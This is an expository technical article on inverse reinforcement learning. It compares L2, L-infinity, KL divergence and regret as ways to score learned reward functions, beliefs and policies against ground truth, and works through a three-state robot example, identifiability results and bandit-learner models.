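# Metrics for comparing learned reward functions, beliefs and policies with ground-truth values

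## Rewards, beliefs and softmax policies, and the basic ways to measure error in them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers look for a reward function that would explain the actions the agent takes in different situations. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent can take, and the agent tries to collect a high total. Biologists have used IRL to understand animals, and Google has used it to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Economists have worked on almost the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

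Researchers can't observe a person's reward function directly, so they usually test IRL methods on simulated agents. They give the agent a reward function, beliefs about its world and a way of choosing actions, which serve as the ground truth. They then apply the method to the agent's behaviour alone and measure how close its estimates are to the ground truth. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure closeness, because reward functions that differ in many of their values can produce identical behaviour, and almost equal ones can produce opposite behaviour.

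### A robot with three states and two actions

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step before the agent receives it. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

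In one example, a simulated robot starts on a river bank. If it walks along the bank, it ends up in an empty shed. If it tries to cross the bridge, it reaches a charger with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in the shed. In the shed and at the charger, both actions leave the robot where it is. Each step at the charger earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

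How good an action is depends on its immediate reward and on where it leads. The action value Q(s, a) adds the two together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)).

This is the soft Bellman equation. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. (Economists usually write β for the discount factor.) The policy then follows from the softmax formula:

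π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it increasingly chooses the action with the highest Q. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum. With k actions, it lies between the highest Q value in the state and that value plus (log k)/β. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives these bounds for β = 1.

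For the robot with β = 1, the shed has a value of log 2/(1 − γ), or 1.39, because the soft value includes a bonus for having two actions available. The charger has a value of (1 + log 2)/(1 − γ), or 3.39. On the bank, walking has a value of 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.69, and crossing has a value of 0.5 × (0.8 × 3.39 + 0.2 × 1.39) = 1.49. Under the softmax formula, this difference of 0.8 gives a 69 per cent chance of crossing.

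This calculation uses the probabilities the robot believes. If the bridge holds 80 per cent of the time but the robot believes it holds half the time, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the robot crosses 62 per cent of the time. A robot with correct beliefs and a charger reward of 0.625 would cross just as often, so different combinations of reward and belief can produce the same behaviour.

The soft Bellman equation defines Q in terms of itself, and Kang proves that it has exactly one solution. Take two guesses at Q whose entries differ by at most Δ, and put each into the right-hand side. The two sets of V values also differ by at most Δ, because raising every Q value in a state by Δ raises the smoothed maximum by exactly Δ. The discount factor then shrinks the difference to at most γΔ. Repeating the calculation from any starting guess therefore converges to a single Q, so the reward, believed transitions,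 γ and β together determine one Q and one policy. For the robot, the largest possible error halves every round, so ten rounds cut it to less than a thousandth of its initial size.

The two fields explain the policy's randomness differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, but its choices look random because its rewards are subject to private shocks that the observer can't see. In machine learning, the agent earns a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its policy. Kang shows that both accounts lead to the same equations when the shocks and the bonus have matching scales, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them. Some experiments use a simpler agent that applies the softmax formula to ordinary optimal values, which use a plain maximum instead of the smoothed one. The robot behaves identically under either version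 because the randomness bonus is the same in the shed as at the charger, but in most environments the two policies differ somewhat.

### L2, L∞, KL divergence and regret

The plainest way to score an estimated reward is to treat it as a list of numbers. The robot's reward has six, one for each pair of state and action. The L2 distance between two lists x and y is

L2(x, y) = √ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and the L∞ distance is the single largest gap, maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|. Suppose an estimate puts the charger's reward at 0.1 instead of 1, for both actions. The L2 distance is then 1.27 and the L∞ distance 0.9. The same formulas apply to lists of Q values or of believed probabilities. L2 grows as more entries go wrong, whereas L∞ depends only on the worst one, which makes it convenient for guarantees. If no Q value is off by more than ε, for instance, the log-odds between any two actions are off by at most 2βε.

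Neither distance accounts for how the agent uses the numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two examples. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original in L2 without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank all policies in opposite order. For the robot, a 0.01 reward and a 0.01 penalty at the charger are only 0.03 apart, but an agent that always takes the better action crosses the bridge under the reward and walks to the shed under the penalty.

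KL divergence compares policies instead. For a true policy π and an estimate π̂ in one state, the formula, which *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives for any two action distributions, is

KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π̂(a)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. If the robot crosses 69 per cent of the time and the estimate is 99 per cent, the divergence is 0.82 with the true policy first and 0.32 with the estimate first. The first value is larger because it weights the error on walking by the true probability of 31 per cent rather than the estimated 1 per cent.

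If the estimate rules out walking, the term log(0.31/0) makes the first figure infinite. That is harsh but reasonable, since a single observed walk would refute the estimate. The reverse order stays finite, at 0.37, because an action with zero weight drops out of the sum. Two softmax policies never cause this problem, because each gives every action some probability. It arises when the second distribution is a greedy policy, or a table of raw frequencies from so few observations that some action never occurred. To score a whole policy, a researcher also has to average over states. Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it is a natural choice, but errors in rarely visited states then barely affect the score.

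Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Write J(π) for the expected discounted total of true reward under policy π. Then

regret = J(π from the true reward) − J(π from the learned reward).

A robot that always crosses has an expected reward of 0.8, and one that always walks has an expected reward of 0. Under the earlier estimate that puts the charger's reward at 0.1, an agent that always takes the best action still crosses, so the regret is zero despite the L2 distance of 1.27. A softmax agent with β = 1 acting on the same estimate crosses only 52 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.42, against 0.55 for a softmax agent with the true reward, so the regret is 0.14. A regret figure therefore means little unless the rule that turned the reward into a policy is also given.

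In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) work with policies that are optimal for each reward. They warn that in practice a learning algorithm may fail to find a good policy even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable totals. For the robot, this gap is 0.8, so a regret of 0.14 becomes 0.17. They then look for the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret that any choice of policies could produce.

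### Different rewards, same behaviour

Several kinds of change to a reward function do not affect a softmax agent's policy. The simplest is adding a constant c to every reward. This raises every Q value by c/(1 − γ), but the policy stays the same because softmax depends only on differences between Q values in the same state.

Potential shaping is more general. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

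r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the reward may now depend on the next state as well. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs. What the agent gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving, and only the potential of the starting state remains, which no action can alter. Kang gives the argument for softmax policies, here with the signs of the formula above. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action alike, so the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula and cancels. A constant shift is the special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), as Gleave and colleagues point out.

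If the robot's charger has a potential of 2 and the other states have 0, staying at the charger for a step now earns 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0, and arriving there from the bank earns 0.5 × 2 = 1. The robot is now rewarded for reaching the charger rather than for being there, but it still crosses 69 per cent of the time.

S′-redistribution changes rewards across the possible next states while keeping their expected value. For example, the experimenter can give the robot a reward of 0.8 for crossing the bridge, wherever it ends up, instead of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for landing in the shed. Behaviour again stays the same, so an observer can't tell from it whether the robot is rewarded for reaching the charger or for crossing the bridge. The two reward functions are 1.62 apart in L2 distance, but the KL divergence between their policies and the regret are both zero.

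Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This holds for both kinds of softmax agent described above.

Unlike the transformations on that list, positive scaling changes the softmax policy when β is fixed. Doubling every reward preserves the best action and the reward's ranking of all policies, but it also doubles the gap on the bank to 1.6, so the robot crosses 83 per cent of the time. Halving β at the same time restores the original policy, so an observer who does not know β can recover the reward only up to scale.

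This sensitivity to the scale of the reward is hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate show that any continuous rule from rewards to policies that is unaffected by multiplying rewards by a positive constant must give every reward the same policy. Under such a rule, the policy stays the same as a reward shrinks towards zero, so by continuity it must equal the policy for zero reward.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less than a softmax agent. Its behaviour shows which action has the highest value but, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, not how much lower the other actions' values are. Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal leaves this behaviour the same, even if it reorders all the inferior policies.

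These equivalences may not hold in a different environment. If the bridge decays until it holds only 30 per cent of the time, and the robot knows this, the gap on the bank under the true reward falls to 0.3 and the robot crosses 57 per cent of the time. The robot also crosses 57 per cent of the time under the shaped reward that gives 1 on arrival at the charger. Under the flat reward of 0.8 for crossing, it still crosses 69 per cent of the time, because that reward is based on the old odds. A change in transitions therefore breaks the equivalence under S′-redistribution but not under potential shaping. A change in the discount factor does break the equivalence under potential shaping.

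Skalse and Abate prove the general version. If the transitions change even slightly, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour perfectly will have different optimal policies from each other in the new environment.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust state the identification problem as a question about inversion. Discount factor, reward and believed transitions determine a policy. Does the policy determine them in return? The softmax formula gives a first step back:

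log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

For the robot, log(0.69/0.31) returns the gap of 0.8. Behaviour thus fixes the differences between Q values within a state and never their level.

With n states and k actions, a policy has n(k − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. Rawat and Rust count 1 unknown for the discount, n(k − 1) for the reward and n²k for the transitions. With three states and two actions, there are 22 unknowns and 3 observed numbers.

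The transition term counts all 18 probabilities, but only 12 are free because the three probabilities for each state and action sum to one. The reward term leaves out one reward per state, as if the researcher already knew it. If no rewards are known in advance, there are six to find.

| Three states, two actions | Rawat and Rust's formula | Free numbers, one reward per state known | Free numbers, all rewards unknown |
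|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Believed transitions | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Total unknown | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| Numbers in the policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On any version of the count the policy falls far short. Counting is only a rule of thumb for equations of this kind, but for the reward there is a proof. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer already knows the transitions, the discount factor and the inverse temperature. That leaves nk rewards and n(k − 1) policy numbers, so n are still free, which is three for the robot. The free numbers turn out to be the values of the states. For any values v(s) one cares to pick, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

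r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. The robot's reward is then −0.37 for crossing, −1.17 for walking, and −0.69 for every action in the shed and at the charger. This reward fits the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it no longer makes the charger a goal. Rawat and Rust give the same "trivial estimator" as a cautionary example.

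Later work refines this result, but the ambiguity remains. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same family of rewards and selects one member by least squares. Researchers call this kind of selection canonicalisation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can take any value where the agent has zero probability of going.

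Identifying a single reward function requires an extra assumption. A common one, described in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state. This supplies the n missing numbers, and the other rewards then follow from the policy. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

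The robot example shows how they differ. The assumption that the reward for walking is zero in every state is correct on the bank and in the shed but wrong at the charger. It gives an estimated reward of 0.8 for crossing and zero for everything else, which is the flat reward for crossing bridges. Kang is right that the assumption excludes no observable policy. But once the bridge decays, the estimate predicts that the robot will cross 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 57 per cent. This error matters because economists mostly want reward estimates for predicting behaviour in changed conditions.

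Observing behaviour under more varied conditions is a safer remedy where it is possible. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transitions, can determine the reward up to an additive constant. Observing the robot on both the sound and the decayed bridge would be enough to reveal the flat payment.

Inferring beliefs from behavior also requires outside information. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real frequencies, which researchers can estimate from data. Alternatively, researchers who know the reward can solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis servers. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, so the direction of a serve is evidence of how the player thinks that direction affects the chance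 of winning. Even with the reward known, the researchers had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

### Why the tests use simulated agents

A researcher who has only behavioural data can check an estimated reward only against behaviour, and the log-probability reward always passes that check. Researchers need the true values to test whether a low L2 distance or a low KL divergence predicts how well an estimate will perform in a changed environment, and they need the true reward to calculate regret at all. With a simulated agent, the experimenter knows the true values and can compute each measure, change the environment, run the agent again on its true reward and see which measures predicted the estimate's errors.

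Ground-truth values are seldom available for people. Gleave and colleagues write that comparison with a true reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks", and that in complex tasks users may be unable to introspect on their own reward. People are also not softmax planners. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human data and data from the standard models, and a large body of evidence that people do not discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. A simulated softmax agent obeys the model exactly, so a good score on it shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, which is probably the easiest case.

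When no true reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different techniques or data sets produce and putting more trust in the larger groups. This helps if the techniques make independent errors. But if they all fix the reward for walking at zero, they will all wrongly infer that the robot likes crossing bridges.

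## Three estimates of one reward, scored by L2, KL and regret

The basic measures can disagree even when there are only three actions to choose from. Suppose a simulated agent chooses repeatedly among actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. There is only one state and no choice affects later rounds, so rewards can replace Q values in the softmax formula. With β = 1, the agent takes the actions with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

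Three IRL methods each return an estimate of these rewards. Estimate A adds 5 to each true reward, and estimate B multiplies each true reward by 3. Estimate C is (0.4, 0.5, −1), which is exactly right for the third action but ranks the first two in the wrong order by a small margin.

| Estimate | Rewards | Softmax policy | L2 distance | KL, estimate first | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 5, 4) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
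| B | (3, 0, −3) | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.5, −1) | 0.425, 0.470, 0.105 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 1 |

The regret column gives the regret of an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. With estimate C, this agent takes the second action and earns 0 instead of 1. A scores worst on L2, B on KL divergence and C on regret.

### Why the rankings differ

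The measures disagree because each is zero for a different set of estimates. The L2 distance is zero only for (1, 0, −1) itself. The KL divergence is zero for every shifted copy (1 + c, c, −1 + c). Regret is zero for any estimate that ranks the first action highest.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to a reward that leaves the set of optimal policies the same. A new reward has the same optimal policies if we can assign each state s a value Ψ(s) such that the new reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state averages exactly Ψ(s) for the originally optimal actions and less for all others. With a single state, this only requires the same action to have the highest reward.

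A's L2 distance of 8.66 comes entirely from the added constant, which no observer could detect from a softmax agent's choices. Subtracting each reward function's mean before comparing reduces A's distance to zero and leaves B and C at 2.83 and 0.78, so L2 then gives the same ranking as KL. Metrics such as STARC also remove differences in scale, so they would score both A and B at zero.

B's error is equivalent to using an inverse temperature of 3 instead of 1, which makes no difference to an agent that always takes the best action. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes the first action 95 per cent of the time under B, compared with 67 per cent under the true reward. It therefore earns more true reward per round under B (0.95 instead of 0.58), which gives a regret of −0.37.

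KL nevertheless ranks B last, and a result in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains why. If the agent values the randomness of its policy as well as its reward, then its loss from following another policy is 1/β times the KL divergence between the two policies, with the other policy as the first argument. (Liu writes β for the temperature itself and so multiplies by it.) Here, B raises the agent's expected reward by 0.373 but lowers its policy's entropy by 0.625, for a net loss of 0.25, which equals B's KL score.

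Whether B is a bad estimate therefore depends on why the agent's choices vary. If the agent wants variety, acting on B would make it give up too much of that variety, but if the variation consists of mistakes, acting on B would correct most of them.

### The two directions of KL for an overconfident estimate

B's divergence is 0.49 with the true policy first, instead of 0.25. Most of the difference comes from the third action, which the true agent takes 9 per cent of the time and B's agent 0.2 per cent. The logarithm of that ratio is 3.64. The third action contributes 0.33 to the total when weighted by the true probability and −0.01 when weighted by B's, because reversing the policies changes the logarithm's sign.

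The gap between the two directions of KL divergence widens as the estimate becomes more extreme. If an estimate multiplies the true rewards by 10, KL(estimate ‖ truth) is 0.41 and barely increases with larger multiples, while KL(truth ‖ estimate) is 3.42 and keeps growing in proportion to the multiple. For C, which spreads its probability more evenly, the two directions give 0.13 and 0.12.

A researcher who wants to predict the agent's choices has reason to put the truth first in the KL divergence, because that order heavily penalises an estimate that gives almost no probability to something the agent does. Putting the estimate first suits someone who plans to act on it, because that order penalises probability placed on bad actions and penalises B only lightly, since B moves probability to the best action.

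### An agent that is still learning

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its own rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a system that recommends films to a user who is still finding out which genres they enjoy. The user's early choices are partly experiments, so treating them as nearly optimal would misrepresent the user's taste.

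In their model, a learner acts for T rounds and observes its rewards. A predictor observes only the actions and must produce a reward estimate in every round. The paper is theoretical and gives proofs rather than simulations. Its authors measure the predictor's error in three ways, each summed over all rounds:

- The best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking the action that looks best under each estimate. It is the regret from the table above, added up.
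- The KL measure compares the softmax policies that the estimated and true rewards produce, with the estimate first.
- The norm measures add up the L2 or L∞ distances between the estimated and true rewards.

If the predictor returned C in every round, its best-response distance after 1,000 rounds would be 1,000 and its L2 total would be 781. Linear growth like this means the predictor never improves. If a total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average error shrinks towards zero.

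The results depend on how the learner behaves. A no-regret learner may use any method, as long as the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. A softmax learner applies the softmax formula with a fixed β to its current reward estimates, which converge to the truth. For a problem with one state and k actions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the following:

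| Learner | Best-response distance | KL between softmax policies | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | At most 1 + f(T) | Grows linearly in the worst case | Grows linearly in the worst case |
| Softmax | Conjectured to grow more slowly than T | Conjectured to be of order β√(kT) | Proved to grow more slowly than T |

The same pattern holds with several states, except that the predictor estimates Q values and the first bound becomes the number of states plus f(T). For the KL and L∞ measures, the paper suggests weighting each state by the square root of the share of rounds the learner has spent there. A state visited in 1 per cent of rounds gets a weight of 0.1, so errors about rarely visited states count for little.

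### What a no-regret learner gives away

The proof of the 1 + f(T) bound uses a predictor that, in each round, assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Anyone acting on this estimate copies the learner one round late, and so loses what the learner loses plus the loss from an arbitrary first guess, which is at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In the three-action example, rewards span a range of 2, so the first guess can add up to 2 to the regret. Suppose the learner tries each action once, in order, and then settles on the first. Its total regret is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A copier that starts with the third action has a total regret of 2 + 3 = 5, with 2 from its first guess and 3 from copying the learner, and it adds no regret after that.

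The copier's final estimate is (1, 0, 0). Its regret is zero, but its L2 error is 1 and its KL divergence is 0.07 in every later round. If the first action became unavailable, this estimate would give no reason to choose the second over the third, although the second's true reward is higher by 1. C, which had the worst regret in the original problem, would lead to the correct choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying only the best action "might not be very useful in practice", because one often wants a reward that also works in a different environment.

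No predictor can do better in general. The proof uses a learner that plays the first action in every round. With three actions, this learner has zero regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These two reward vectors are 0.82 apart in L2 but lead to identical behaviour, so any estimate must be at least 0.41 away from one of them in every round.

This learner always plays the first action and would fail badly if another action were best, so it isn't no-regret in the usual sense, which requires low regret in every problem of a given type. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that does have low regret in all such problems. It picks actions at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), then commits to whichever earned most. Its random choices are unrelated to the rewards, so an observer learns which action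 earned most but nothing about the margin.

The result changes if the observer knows the learner's method and the method responds to rewards along the way. Guo and colleagues recover the actual rewards from a single sequence of choices for two standard families of such algorithms, because when a learner gives up on an action depends on how bad that action is. They assume that the observer knows the best action's reward, which rules out errors like A's. They also prove that, in the worst case, the average error for an action is at least 1/16 divided by the square root of the expected number of times the learner tries it.

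Efficient learners seldom try bad actions, so this limit falls slowly. If the number of times they try them grows with log T, going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the limit by a factor of only 1.4.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, respond by changing the ground truth to the learner's current beliefs about the gaps between actions, which may differ from the true gaps. For a family of randomised learners, an observer who knows the choice probabilities exactly can recover these beliefs without error. With estimated probabilities, the method becomes unstable as the learner settles on one action. For a softmax agent with two actions and β = 1, misjudging a probability of 0.50 as 0.51 changes the inferred gap by 0.04, but misjudging 0.98 as 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Petriconi and colleagues therefore score only rounds in which the learner picks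 an action other than its eventual favourite, and in which both that action and the favourite had a reasonable chance of being picked.

An observer can learn much more about the rewards by intervening than by only watching. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, let the observer add payments to the learner's rewards. In the three-action example, payments of 0, 1 and 2 would make all the actions equally good, which reveals the gaps between their rewards. The procedure adjusts the payments in response to the learner's choices and works for any no-regret learner whose regret grows no faster than √T. The paper measures accuracy by L∞ error after the best possible shift, so A would have zero error.

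For one learner with k actions, the procedure needs on the order of k³/ε² rounds, where ε is the permitted error. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) has since reduced the k³ to k.

### Why a softmax learner reveals more

A softmax learner with a fixed β never stops choosing inferior actions. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the agent in the example takes the second action 24 per cent of the time and the third 9 per cent. It loses an average of 0.42 per round compared with always taking the first action, so it isn't a no-regret learner. The predictor can measure the gaps in reward because the agent keeps choosing inferior actions.

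The predictor in the L∞ proof finds the reward whose softmax policy matches the frequencies of the learner's actions so far. Since any shifted copy would match equally well, it picks the one whose entries add up to a known total σ:

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions] + σ/k,

where p(a) is the observed frequency of action a. Suppose the three actions occur 66, 25 and 9 times in 100 rounds. With σ = 0 and β = 1, the estimate is (0.99, 0.02, −1.00).

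The formula also shows how estimates like A and B can arise. With perfect frequencies, a predictor would return A if it used σ = 15 and B if it used β = 1/3. The L∞ guarantee assumes that σ and β are both correct.

Rare actions can also produce a large L∞ error even when the KL divergence is small. If the counts were 68, 27 and 5, which is well within normal variation, the estimate would be (1.18, 0.25, −1.43), with an L∞ error of 0.43 and a KL divergence of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound therefore divides by the smallest action probability, and it starts only after the learner has taken every action at least once. If the learner's own errors add up to about √T, the predictor's total L∞ error is also of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

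In the one-state case, this guarantee already settles part of what the paper leaves as conjecture. If no reward is off by more than δ, the action that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the true best, and the KL divergence is at most β²δ²/2. For C, δ is 0.6, so the bounds are 1.2 for regret and 0.18 for KL, compared with actual values of 1 and 0.13. So if the total L∞ error grows more slowly than T, the best-response distance and the KL divergence do too. It is still open whether a bound like β√(kT) holds without getting worse as some action becomes rare.

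### From L2 error to KL error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their negative result for KL on their negative result for L2, arguing that a large L2 distance implies a large KL divergence. Estimate A contradicts this as a general statement, with an L2 distance of 8.66 and a KL divergence of zero. The inequality in their proof is

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ ½ L2(p, q)²,

where p and q are policies. It is correct, but the L2 result to which they apply it concerns rewards.

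Fixing the sum of the rewards, as they do for the softmax learner, rules out A. The size of the rewards also needs a limit. The rewards (100, 0, −100) and (200, 0, −200) both sum to zero and are 141 apart in L2 distance, but a softmax agent with β = 1 almost always takes the first action under either one, so the KL divergence between the two policies is almost zero.

The negative result still holds. The two rewards in the proof, (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), both sum to 1, so neither is the other plus a constant. Their softmax policies at β = 1 are (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which are 0.30 apart in L2. Any policy the predictor implies must differ from at least one of them. Applying the inequality to the policies shows that, under one of the two rewards, the total KL divergence grows at least linearly, though the guaranteed rate is small, an average of 0.011 per round.

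### From KL error to regret

They also state that if the total KL divergence is at most f(T), the best-response distance is at most a constant times f(T). That constant can be large. Suppose two actions have true rewards (ε, 0) and estimated rewards (−ε, 0), with β = 1. The estimate ranks the wrong action first, so the regret is ε, while the KL divergence is about ε²/2. For ε = 0.1, the regret is 0.1 and the divergence is about 0.005, a ratio of 20. For ε = 0.01, the ratio is 200.

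No single constant works for all true rewards, although one exists for any given set of them because the gap between the best action and the next is then fixed. If the gap is 1/√T and the predictor makes this mistake in each of T rounds, the total KL divergence is 0.5 both for 10,000 rounds and for a million, but the total regret rises from 100 to 1,000.

The authors' own proof arrives at a bound of the right form. It limits the regret in a round to

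(1/β) log [(1 + kδ) / (1 − kδ)], where δ = √(KL/2),

provided kδ is below 1. For small errors this is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Adding up the rounds gives a total regret of order √(T × total KL) for a fixed number of actions and fixed β. If the conjectured KL bound of order √T is correct, it therefore implies a best-response distance of order T^(3/4), not √T. The average regret still goes to zero, only more slowly.

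The same square root appears in research on learning from rewards. Liu shows that coming within ε of the best combination of reward and entropy takes on the order of 1/ε samples once ε is below the temperature, whereas coming within ε of the best reward alone takes on the order of 1/ε². Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with very low regret on the combined objective may not have the lowest possible regret on reward alone.

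A KL score therefore guarantees good choices only when it is very low. With two actions and β = 1, an estimate that barely reverses their order has a divergence of about ε²/8. If an agent always takes the action that looks best, a researcher would need a KL divergence below roughly 0.00001 to guarantee regret below 0.01.

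## Learning rates and temperatures recovered from bandit choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists fit models of softmax learners to the choices of people and animals. Their standard experiment is the bandit task, in which a participant repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, without knowing how often each one gives a reward.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the usual model. The participant holds a value Q for each arm, which starts at zero. A choice earns a reward r of 1 if the arm pays and 0 if it doesn't, and the value of the chosen arm then moves part of the way towards that reward:

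Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. A softmax with inverse temperature β turns the values into probabilities for the next choice.

The experimenter sets the payoffs here, so the rewards are known and the unknowns are α and β. Some researchers want the parameters themselves, for instance to compare people with schizophrenia to healthy controls. Others want the value of each arm on each trial, so they can look for brain activity that tracks it. An estimate may be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

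### The trade-off between learning rate and temperature

Suppose there are two arms and the participant's first choice earns a reward of 1. The value of that arm rises from 0 to the learning rate α and the other stays at 0, so the log-odds of choosing the same arm again are αβ, where β is the inverse temperature. An agent with α = 0.2 and β = 5 and an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 2 both have log-odds of 1 and repeat the choice 73 per cent of the time, although the first learns more slowly and responds more strongly to differences in value.

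Later trials separate them:

| Outcomes so far, all from the same arm | Chance of choosing it again, α = 0.2, β = 5 | Chance of choosing it again, α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 73% | 73% |
| Two rewards | 86% | 82% |
| One reward, then none | 69% | 62% |
| A long run of rewards | 99% | 88% |

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains the pattern. Its β, called reward sensitivity, multiplies the reward inside the update instead of the values in the softmax formula, but has the same effect on choices. Unchosen arms also lose value at the rate α. A reward on the latest trial then adds αβ to an arm's value, one a trial earlier adds αβ(1 − α), one two trials earlier adds αβ(1 − α)², and so on. The first of these weights gives only the product αβ. The speed at which the weights fall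 gives α, and dividing the product by α gives β.

The number of choices needed to tell the two agents apart depends on the outcomes. If the slow learner is the true agent, the KL divergence between the two agents' next choices is 0.006 after two rewards and 0.010 after a reward and a miss. At 0.010 per trial, an observer would need about 300 choices before the evidence typically favoured the true agent by 20 to 1. After a long run of rewards, the divergence is 0.10, and about 30 choices would be enough.

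Very slow learning makes α and β even harder to separate. When α is small, a short run of n rewards produces log-odds of about nαβ, so the choices still constrain little except the product αβ. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) used a task with deterministic outcomes, and the two parameters traded off so strongly that the researchers could not estimate them separately and instead fixed α at 0.06 for every participant.

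### Two metrics on the same simulated agents

Zhu and colleagues tested several fitting methods on simulated agents in six settings, each with 1,000 sessions of 200 trials. In the two-armed settings, one arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance on each trial that these probabilities would be reshuffled. In the ten-armed settings, the reward probabilities ranged from 5 to 100 per cent and stayed fixed. They drew α at random between 0 and 1, and β between 0 and 5 for two arms or between 5 and 10 for ten. In the simplest settings, one α and one β applied to every arm. In the others, each arm had its own pair, and the most complex agents had a second pair per arm for a tendency to repeat actions.

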